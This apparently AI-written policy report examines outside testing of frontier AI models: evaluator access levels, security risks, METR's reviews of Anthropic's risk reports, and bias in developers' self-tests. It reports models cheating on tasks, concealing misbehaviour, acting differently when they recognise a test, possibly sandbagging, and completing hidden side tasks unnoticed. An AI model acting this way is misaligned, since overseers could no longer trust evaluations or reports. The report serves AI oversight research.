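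A different weakness of government testing is that outsiders often can't check it. The UK's AI Security Institute keeps details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, techUK reported, and it withholds some results because they contain sensitive material. Both practices are defensible, since a developer could train a model to pass a known test and a full biology report might help an attacker. But the public then has to trust the government instead of the company. Government laboratories can also have accidents. The institute has published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of its routine cyber evaluations. In October 2026, it described new security measures and said more work remained.

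The remaining objection is that legislators would set rules before the science is settled. If the UK institute can't certify a model as safe, a private auditor with less access to secrets probably can't either. Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated, because a developer may find ways to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Leading companies release a new model about every two months, by Kalkar and colleagues' count, so an annual audit would have to cover about six releases, most of them already in use.

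Both groups of researchers reply that the rules can develop as the methods do. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially. Kalkar and colleagues would begin by licensing IVOs on what a supervisor can already verify, such as expertise and quality control, and require particular tests only after someone has shown that they work. Under Illinois's approach, developers review their frameworks every year, which keeps the rules current but leaves the companies in charge of them.

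Legislators could require developers to admit auditors, keep records and answer questions before there is agreement on what counts as passing a test. They could add pass thresholds later.

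## How much access a sound test needs

Lawmakers who require a developer to admit evaluators must also decide what access the evaluators get. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice promise them "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't explain what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition. It considers access to the model, information about the model, and time separately, because a tester can have plenty of one and too little of another, and then combines them into three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3.

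### From queries to internals

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Business days | What a tester can find out | What a tester can still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1, black-box | Queries before release; helpful-only versions; full reasoning; versions from earlier in training; filters on or off | Standing instructions given to the model; dangerous topics in the training data; outline of internal test results; how the safeguards work | At least 20 | Whether known methods bring out a dangerous ability or break the safeguards | Abilities that need unusual prompts or further training |
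| AL2, grey-box | AL1, plus fine-tuning on the tester's own data, token probabilities, sampling controls and the filters' responses | AL1, plus the product's settings and tools, and detailed internal test methods | At least 20 | How far a skilled attacker could push the model | Hidden behaviour that never appears in the outputs |
| AL3, white-box | AL2, plus reading and changing the model's internal states, and direct access to the filters | AL2, plus the make-up of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 | Whether internal states match what the model writes; whether the company's evidence supports its claims | Internal states that the tester misreads |

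AL1 gives testers more access than the term "black-box" suggests. They can turn off the filters, read the model's full reasoning and query a helpful-only version, so refusals should hide much less of what the model can do from them than from the public. But they still see only what the model writes in response to prompts someone thought to try.

Two of the tools at AL2 reduce this problem. One is fine-tuning, in which the tester trains the model further on examples of the task. This can bring out abilities that prompting misses, so it gives a better estimate of the most the model can do. It is especially valuable when customers can also fine-tune the model, because attackers can then do the same.

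The other tool is token probabilities. If a model gives a dangerous correct answer with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in 1,000, a tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no success, and needs about 3,000 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%. A determined attacker may well make that many. At AL2, the tester can take a known correct answer and multiply the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token, which gives *p* directly. This works well for short answers but is less useful when a model reasons at length first, because a huge number of chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer.

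At AL3, the tester can also examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, for signs of something the model hasn't written down. Researchers have found examining activations useful on open-source models. But in January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model, so its value there was still a prediction.

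Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with much greater abilities than their predecessors, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the results. This is somewhat circular, because nobody knows how much a model's abilities have grown until someone has tested it. The developer's own early results would therefore determine how much access outside evaluators get. Starting every new frontier model at AL2 would avoid this problem, and they think companies can clearly provide AL2 today.

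Time limits how much testers can do with other kinds of access. With three weeks or less, they usually can't design new tests, build a harness suited to the model or rerun tests that failed. Extra documents help little if the team has no time to read them. Access to token probabilities can partly make up for a short test, because testers then need fewer samples. But even complete documentation is a poor substitute for white-box access for finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off.

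### Why black-box results can mislead

People who can test only the public product get the most distorted results. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks given to Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. An outsider testing Opus 5.5's hacking skills would therefore mostly be scoring Opus 4.8. The rerouting is a sensible safeguard, but it means a low score is almost no evidence that Opus 5.5 lacks those skills.

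Even when nothing blocks the model, a tester who sees only its final answers can't easily tell whether a poor result came from a weak model or weak elicitation. Seeing the model's full reasoning helps, because it may show that a tool failed or that the model had the answer but declined to give it.

Stephen Casper, who helped define the access levels, and other colleagues made the general case for more than black-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) summarise part of their argument in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. A black-box tester can try only a limited number of inputs, and the tester's own assumptions shape which ones. A tester who doesn't know how the model was built may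 also misidentify the cause of an answer. Casper and his co-authors add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors. They want auditors to have white-box access, along with information about training and safety filters. Auditors could work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

As with open evaluation, reassuring results are the main problem, because a working attack is convincing even to people who can't see the model's activations. Evaluators need harder tasks as well as more access, since deeper access can't make up for poor tasks. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning but still couldn't reliably estimate its abilities, because the model cheated so often. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities in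 AI research were getting harder to measure.

### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research bases its case for white-box access on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. Its 2026 paper with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and measured how often it then took covert actions. The model took them less often when its reasoning included passages about possibly being in a test. Removing such passages raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them in another comparison lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

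Ordinary black-box access doesn't let a tester edit a model's reasoning like this, and companies are adding restrictions. According to Help Net Security, new API accounts for Opus 5.5 can't edit Claude's earlier context. Anthropic introduced this restriction to make the model harder to copy, but it would probably also prevent outsiders with these accounts from repeating the o3 experiment, though Anthropic could exempt evaluators.

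A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found internal signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned being tested in 0.8%. Using another method that turns activations into readable text, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16% of the time in a model that never mentioned it. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have missed most of these cases. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations of being tested in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased.

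Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to see a model's raw reasoning and activations, be able to fine-tune it, and get versions with fewer safeguards. If the company tests its model with evaluation awareness suppressed, outsiders should be able to do the same unless the company shows they don't need to. This seems fair, because otherwise a developer could use a tool that nobody else has to find a problem, and outsiders could neither confirm the finding nor discover a similar one.

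Apollo specialises in detecting deception and would benefit from wider access, but the experiments it cites involved OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem. A more important limitation is that the experiments mostly measured how models behave rather than what they can do. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the corresponding worry is that a model will deliberately do badly. Apollo looked for this in GPT-5.5 and did not find it.

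The case for AL3 is much stronger for tests of deception than for tests of virology or hacking. Fine-tuning at AL2 should recover many of the abilities a model holds back, because the tester can train the model on correct answers. A company that claims its model has no hidden aims needs stronger evidence, and testers can't get it from outputs alone.

### What evaluators actually received

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it gave METR (2026) API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked the usual safeguards. METR could also see the raw reasoning. OpenAI supplied a guide to its Codex harness and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks. This comes close to AL1, though METR doesn't mention access to earlier versions of the model or say how many days of access it had.

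The information OpenAI supplied turned out to be as important as access to the model. Since METR could not trust its own measurement, it relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's openness made a conclusion possible, but it also meant that METR was judging the model partly on figures from its developer.

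METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days in September, half the minimum that the EU's Code treats as appropriate for most tests. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. It ran five tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget, and called its evaluation preliminary. It didn't assess the model's alignment or try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes external testing as consistent with the company's own finding on AI research. That may be accurate, but it doesn't confirm that the model is below a threshold.

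Other evaluators have had less time. Apollo and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra. Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days. By their standard, several of the best-known outside tests did not reach even the lowest level.

Government testers have sometimes received more access. When the British and American institutes attacked the safeguards on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the companies gave them several versions of their filters, along with scores, design details and known weaknesses. Some of this is AL2 access, so companies can provide it when they want help with a specific problem.

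METR has also had access to information that no model test could provide. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted version of an earlier report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Evaluators have spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring at each of the two companies, which is closer to embedded work.

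METR's reasoning about Sol shows why it wants this kind of access. Sol's cheating and concealment of misbehaviour were fairly overt, and OpenAI detected them. METR found this reassuring because it suggested OpenAI would catch worse behaviour too. If a later model appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. A conventional pre-release test can't distinguish such evasion from a real improvement, because the evidence is in the company's training and monitoring systems.

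### The security risks of wider access

Much of the access that helps testers would also help thieves. Hurel and colleagues rated eight kinds of access by the security risks they create, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from frontier AI companies. Google supported the project. A High rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access, Medium means the access meaningfully helps an attacker, and Low means its contribution is indirect or limited. The table shows some of the ratings.

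| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries and outputs | Medium | n/a | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | n/a | Medium | High | n/a |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | n/a | Medium | Low | High | n/a |
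| Evaluation data and results | n/a | Low | Medium | High | n/a |

Even ordinary queries carry some risk, because a competitor can train a copy on a model's answers. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals, including by fine-tuning, the most dangerous kind of access. But Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning at AL2, a level they think is unlikely to pose significant security risks.

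The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The RUSI rating covers everything from fine-tuning to rewriting a model's safety controls, and much of the danger is that someone might alter the model that customers use. An evaluator can't alter that model by fine-tuning an isolated copy on the developer's servers, and Hurel and colleagues themselves recommend this isolation. The remaining danger is that someone steals access to a copy without safeguards.

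The two groups also use the same labels differently. Charnock and colleagues include raw reasoning at AL1, while Hurel and colleagues place it at AL2. The RUSI version of AL3 lists the weights, but the original doesn't. A system card that said only that evaluators had "AL2 access" would therefore be ambiguous. For now, developers should list exactly what they provided.

Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative, and most of their real-world examples don't involve evaluators. In the closest example, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023 without adequate restrictions, and the full model, including its weights, appeared on a public file-sharing network.

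METR's record offers more direct evidence about evaluators. In August, METR (2026) described two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server when a software fault silently switched off the server's login check. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in credits for public models. METR was slow to notice because its normal work uses so many tokens and because the developer had donated the credits, so no bill arrived.

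In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing their credentials, possibly to gain access to frontier models. During the same period, a flaw in METR's public transcript viewer made some unpublished data accessible in principle. The database behind it should have held only data from non-sensitive models, but someone had included sensitive outputs by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR and its security consultants found no evidence that the attackers had obtained sensitive information in either incident.

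Both incidents support the developers' concern. METR regularly handles confidential material and had already invested in protecting it, yet a personal server and a misplaced dataset were enough to cause them. The incidents also show that how a developer grants access affects how much a thief can take. The March attacker got no sensitive data because METR had never given that researcher access to any. API access is also safer than sharing weights, because a developer can cancel a stolen key but can't recover stolen weights.

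### Secure rooms, remote systems and vetted staff

Developers can grant deep access without handing over the model, but each method makes the tester's work harder. The simplest method is a secure room on the company's premises, where screened visitors read documents or run tests under supervision. This works well for confidential reports but is awkward for long agent tests, because evaluators may have to work without their own software and computing power. If they can't take transcripts away, they also have to finish their analysis before they leave.

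With remote access, testers don't have to travel. They send permitted operations, such as a fine-tuning job or a request for activations, to a system that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. But the developer decides which operations to offer, so a tester with an unexpected idea may have to ask for a new one and wait. Hurel and colleagues also recommend logging sessions and reviewing patterns of queries. This could help catch someone trying to steal the model, but it could also let the developer see the test questions, so nobody who trains models should have access to the logs.

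Secure enclaves, protected computing environments that can keep each side's material hidden from the other, could solve part of this problem. Charnock and colleagues think enclaves need to be more efficient for very large computations before developers can rely on them. They still require all parties to be online at the same time.

Vetting reduces the risk from testers. A developer can screen the evaluator's staff, inspect its security before granting access and issue accounts that expire automatically. The evaluator bears most of the cost. After its incidents, METR hired a security lead, paid for more outside help and planned to recruit a full-time security engineer. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026, so METR can afford these measures, but few university groups could. Strict vetting would leave deep access to a handful of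 well-funded organisations, which would have to cover most of the field.

For testing dangerous capabilities, remote access at AL2 looks like the best compromise. Evaluators could use fine-tuning and token probabilities while the developer kept the weights, and the developer could cut off a stolen account. Secure rooms are better suited to the documents and internal records that evaluators need for questions about deception or the developer's own use of its models.

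### Comparing the levels

Researchers could measure the value of each level of access. Comparing existing tests won't show it, because they often differ in other ways too, as OpenAI's and the AI Security Institute's simulations with Astra did.

In a better experiment, researchers would take several versions of one model and train some of them to have a dangerous ability and hide it. Teams of similar skill would get AL1, AL2 or AL3 access, with the same tasks, token budget and number of days. The teams would not know which versions had the hidden ability, and the people grading their reports would not know each team's access level. The graders would count the hidden abilities each team missed and its false alarms. Researchers should vary the testing time separately, so that they don't mistake the benefit of more time for the benefit of better tools.

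If the AL2 teams found nearly everything the AL3 teams did, developers would have good reason to withhold activations in most capability tests. If the AL1 teams often missed abilities that the others found, a company could no longer cite a clean result from a ten-day API test as strong evidence that its model lacked such abilities. A planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training, so the researchers would also need to repeat the comparison on a frontier model, with the best result from any team as the reference. They could run the first version on an open-weight model without any developer's permission.

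## Whether developers' tests of their own models are biased

Developers' test results need more outside checking if they are biased. A biased test errs more in one direction than the other, so repeating it doesn't average out the error. Critics of self-assessment suspect that developers' tests make models look less dangerous than they are.

A developer gains from high scores on ordinary abilities, such as programming, because they attract customers, and from low scores on dangerous abilities, because these let it release a model sooner and with fewer restrictions. Both kinds of ability often depend on the same skill. A model that is good at finding bugs in software will also be good at finding bugs to attack, so a company can't easily sell one ability without creating the other. But it can work harder at measuring the one it sells. Even if nobody on a team wants a low score on a hacking test,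 the team might spend a few days on the harness for that test and weeks improving the harness for a coding benchmark that will appear in the launch announcement.

Developers also have reasons not to understate danger. A disaster would harm a company far more than a delayed launch, and reporting a dangerous ability can advertise how powerful a model is. The incentives make bias likely enough to check for, but they don't prove it exists.

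### How bias can enter an honest test

A developer first chooses which threats to study. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found it odd that Anthropic's August 2026 report left hacking out of its core threats, which were misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. He understood the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thought the company had to deal with it in practice. Even a reasonable decision to leave out a threat can make a report more reassuring than it would have been had it covered that threat.

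How much effort testers put in can change the result even when they agree on the task. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten attempts and 99.4% for a hundred. A tester who makes ten attempts and one who makes a hundred could therefore reach opposite conclusions, even if both report their results accurately.

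Attempts aren't always independent. If the model fails because of a badly worded prompt or a missing tool, the hundredth attempt will fail for the same reason as the first. Extra attempts help an attacker most when it's easy to tell whether one worked, such as when a program either breaks into a computer or doesn't. Someone who gets a hundred different answers about growing a virus may have no way to tell which one is right.

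METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) disputes part of Anthropic's evidence that Claude Opus 4 was too unreliable to be dangerous. Anthropic had argued this partly because the model often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. METR pointed out that the published tests didn't include very expensive harnesses, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts, which it thought might make the model reliable on many hour-long software tasks. METR didn't think this would make Opus 4 dangerous, because the harness would be impractical and hour-long tasks were still far below the worrying level. Leaving out such harnesses could matter a great deal when testing a more capable model.

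A company also chooses which models to report on. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says the internal models show that the rate of progress has changed, though someone who looked only at public models could argue that it hadn't, apart from one jump. A developer that reported only on released models could therefore make progress look slower without misstating any scores.

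The choice of measure also affects scores. Anthropic has warned that safety evaluations can be easy to manipulate, and that results can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and how the answers are arranged. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* gives the company's example of a test that counts refusals. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well but fail to direct anyone in crisis towards help.

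Finally, someone has to decide whether a test result crosses a threshold. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, with results from 8% to 35%. Among the most common gaps were the lack of a numerical limit on the risk a company would tolerate and the failure to specify which abilities would make it pause development. These scores measure what companies promise rather than how they test, but a vague threshold is easier for a developer to interpret in its own favor.

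### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The most detailed evidence about one company's self-assessment comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic argues in the reports that the risk from its models is low, and METR checks whether the evidence supports that argument. These reviews are narrower than an assessment METR designs itself, because Anthropic chooses the questions, but they show which mistakes an outsider finds in a developer's reasoning.

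*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR agreed. Its main disagreement was with the claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. It thought the model could in theory do a significant amount of simple misaligned reasoning without writing it down, though METR considered this unlikely.

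The pilot review led to substantial changes. An early draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. After Anthropic revised its report and answered questions, the final version listed nine minor and three significant issues, some of them new. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4. METR's questions also helped Anthropic notice an internal misunderstanding about whether its training methods might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. METR warned that it had taken many answers on trust, and that the process would not withstand a developer that tried to game it.

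Anthropic made a similar argument about Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time it had two major objections. Anthropic had relied on artificial scenarios to test the model's alignment without studying closely whether the model recognised them as tests. The company had also relied mainly on a small survey of its own staff to show that the model's abilities were limited, and METR didn't think the survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

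Anthropic answered some of the objections privately. It explained why the model had become less likely to refuse safety research, and METR dropped that issue. It also gave METR more detail about a scan of its training tasks for incentives to seek power, and METR downgraded that issue from significant to minor. The scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but staff had done a basic check of those by hand.

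#### The staff survey

METR's May 2026 review was much more critical. It covered a section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Because the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

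METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several ways in which Anthropic's staff survey could have encouraged reassuring answers. The most sceptical answer available was that the outcome was unlikely, defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have picked the same answer as one who thought it was close to zero. The introduction told staff that the survey would help the company rule a higher level of risk in or out. The table containing the key question asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

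Five of the 16 employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Contacting only those five was a problem even if nobody pressured them, because some of the other 11 may also have misread the question. Anthropic did not ask them, so the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring. METR called this a minor issue and, from the summaries it received, saw no reason to think the conversations had involved strong pressure.

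One of the five people never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question, but Anthropic's report still counted the missing answer as a no. METR (2026) originally treated this as a significant issue, but removed it from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

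METR also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic had ruled out only the most extreme version of the threat, that the model could fully automate research, and treated this as enough. METR argued that progress could still become dramatically faster if AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate and that, with only that evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion. It based its agreement that the risk was very low on its own tests and on the months Opus 4.6 had been in public use without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of science. METR's agreement is therefore weak evidence of how well Anthropic had judged the risk at launch, before those months of public use.

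#### The August report

In its next report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also assessed the risk from known chemical and biological weapons less favourably, and disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content.

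*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, gives METR's view of that section. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes the review as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and its comments led to small changes in the review but did not change its conclusions.

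The November review came after a much deeper investigation. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold at issue as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached this point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

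METR's accompanying assessment shows why the threshold was hard to apply. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reports. METR also had to estimate how much of the speed-up came from AI, and its best guess was about 80%, according to Rodriguez. Careful people could disagree about whether these figures meant the company had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, thought it had. The company had interpreted an ambiguous result in its own favour, as we would expect if developers were biased, though one such case could also be an ordinary difference of judgment.

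Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on the speed of progress and on where the company stood against its own safety policy, but he didn't say whether the August report had been wrong.

### Which way the errors went

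METR agreed every time that the overall risk was low. It defines a critical issue as one severe enough to make it significantly disagree with a report's key conclusion, and it did not label any issue critical in its reviews from October 2025 to May 2026. The reviews show that METR sometimes accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the evidence for it, though they don't show that Anthropic called a dangerous model safe.

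Most of the errors in the survey made the model look less capable than it was, as did the choice to consider only full automation. The gap in the classifiers made the company's protections look better than they were. This pattern hints at bias, but a careful critic would find the same pattern even if the company were unbiased. METR was looking for weaknesses in an argument that risk was low, and such weaknesses nearly always make the argument too reassuring. Capability tests also tend to underestimate models, no matter who runs them.

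At least one error in a developer's tests made its own model look more dangerous, which fits carelessness better than self-interest. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It later told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably did less well than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes elsewhere in the report.

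The reviews are also limited as evidence because they cover only one company, Anthropic, which agreed to them and in several cases could have vetoed publication. A developer with more to hide would be less likely to invite a reviewer. If Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, its reports may be less biased than is typical.

SecureBio's pilot review of the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons could add evidence in a field that METR says it lacks the expertise to judge. Reviewers with that expertise might ask which harmful requests the filters could have missed and why nobody noticed for eleven months.

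### Comparisons with outside testing and drug trials

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared developers' and outsiders' evaluations on a larger scale, but they studied social impacts, such as bias against social groups, privacy and environmental costs, rather than dangerous capabilities. They examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 evaluations from after release. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

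This comparison shows that developers leave things out, but not that the results they publish are wrong. It may also be weak evidence of how they report dangerous capabilities, which leading developers discuss at much greater length than their environmental impact. Some omissions don't involve tests. For example, only the developer can report where its training data came from, and Reuel and colleagues found in interviews that companies often gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

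Medicine has much better evidence about what happens when a company tests its own product. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined the findings of 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Studies sponsored by manufacturers reported favourable results on effectiveness 27% more often than other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 34% more often. The sponsored studies were no worse on the usual measures of quality, and were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). The reviewers concluded that these measures couldn't explain the difference. A company could produce it by, for example, testing a new drug against a weak competitor.

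The comparison supports the idea that bias can survive in well-conducted tests, but it would be a mistake to apply Cochrane's 27% figure to AI. That figure concerns whether a product works, and the closest equivalent in AI is a benchmark of ordinary ability. Dangerous-capability evaluations are more like studies of a drug's side effects. Lundh and colleagues found only a few comparisons of such studies, and the result was too uncertain to show a difference in either direction.

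Careless work may also help an AI developer more than it helps a drug company. A drug company usually needs a study that finds an effect, and having too few patients or poor measurements makes that less likely. An AI developer benefits when a test finds nothing, which is more likely if the harness is weak or the test is short. However, an AI developer can gain by announcing that its model is powerful enough to be dangerous, whereas a drug company rarely gains by advertising side effects.

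### Evidence that developers' results are sound

Some developers' results closely match those of outside evaluators. SecureBio's score for Astra on its virology test was within about two percentage points of OpenAI's, even though the two organisations handled refusals differently. This suggests that OpenAI ran the test competently and reported the result accurately. The agreement doesn't show whether OpenAI chose the right tests, because both organisations used the same questions. Agreement between tests that different teams designed separately would be stronger evidence.

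Developers have also made choices that count against their own models, such as scoring refusals as successes or holding back a release. Anthropic itself published the gap in its classifiers. These cases show that companies don't always hide bad results, but their tests could still be biased in borderline cases.

Outsiders also make mistakes. After finding that GPT-5.4 had exploited shortcuts, METR more than halved its estimate of how long a task the model could complete. According to thezvi, METR's staff also hadn't expected AI to accelerate Anthropic's research substantially. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a well-informed critic, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 times or more. Anthropic's estimate was more alarming than Greenblatt's, and METR's later findings were closer to Anthropic's.

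METR's own work also shows how hard it is to avoid weak evidence. Its November assessment included informal polls in which employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In May, METR had doubted that people could answer such questions accurately, and that doubt applies equally to answers that make AI look more powerful.

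David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he put more weight on culture than on specific rules or laws. His warning is serious because he saw how the reports were put together, but the quoted passage doesn't accuse OpenAI of slanting its test results. Robinson also led the Astra system card, which thezvi reads as full of alarming findings. If that is right, OpenAI published the bad news but failed to respond to it properly.

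The evidence makes it likely that developers are sometimes biased towards finding their own models safe, mostly in how they choose questions and interpret unclear results. There is little evidence that developers falsify scores. Nobody has yet measured the size of the bias or shown that it has changed a decision to release a model.

### What would settle the matter

Comparing developers' scores with outsiders' scores wouldn't be enough to show whether developers' tests are biased. Developers know their own models better, which should raise their scores, but they may try less hard to find dangerous abilities, which would lower them. These effects could cancel out, leaving the two sets of scores the same.

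Companies could separate these effects by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Suppose companies A and B each test both companies' models with the same tasks and token budget. Let *S*(A, B) be the score that A's team gets from B's model. The average advantage of testing one's own model is then

½ × [*S*(A, A) − *S*(B, A) + *S*(B, B) − *S*(A, B)].

Each team and each model appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so general differences in the teams' skill or the models' ability cancel out. The remainder is the effect of a team testing its own company's model.

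The companies would calculate this advantage separately for ordinary programming tasks and for hacking tasks that need similar skills. Knowledge of the model should help about equally with both. If teams did much better with their own models on programming but not on hacking, they would probably be holding back, consciously or not, on the hacking tasks, where a high score was unwelcome. A similar advantage on both kinds of task would be good evidence against bias in elicitation. Two companies would be too few for a firm answer, but a larger exercise seems possible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which four developers took part.

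Teams that knew about the experiment might try unusually hard, so researchers would also need evidence from real launches. Before testing a new model, a developer could give an outside body its planned tasks, number of attempts, stopping rule and thresholds. The outside body would then rerun a random sample of the tests with a larger budget. It would also check whether the developer had dropped any planned tests or changed a threshold after seeing the results. Drug companies have to register many of their trials in advance for much the same reason.

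## Whether outside evaluators are independent of the developers

Outside evaluators can correct a developer's bias only if they have no reason to go easy on the developer. Most have at least one, and refusing the developer's money removes only some of these reasons.

### How a tie can change a finding

The most familiar tie between evaluators and developers is payment. Kalkar and colleagues compare AI evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that didn't get a top rating for a security from one agency could go to another, and securities backed by risky mortgages ended up with top ratings. An AI evaluator that wants repeat business has a similar reason to interpret an unclear result generously.

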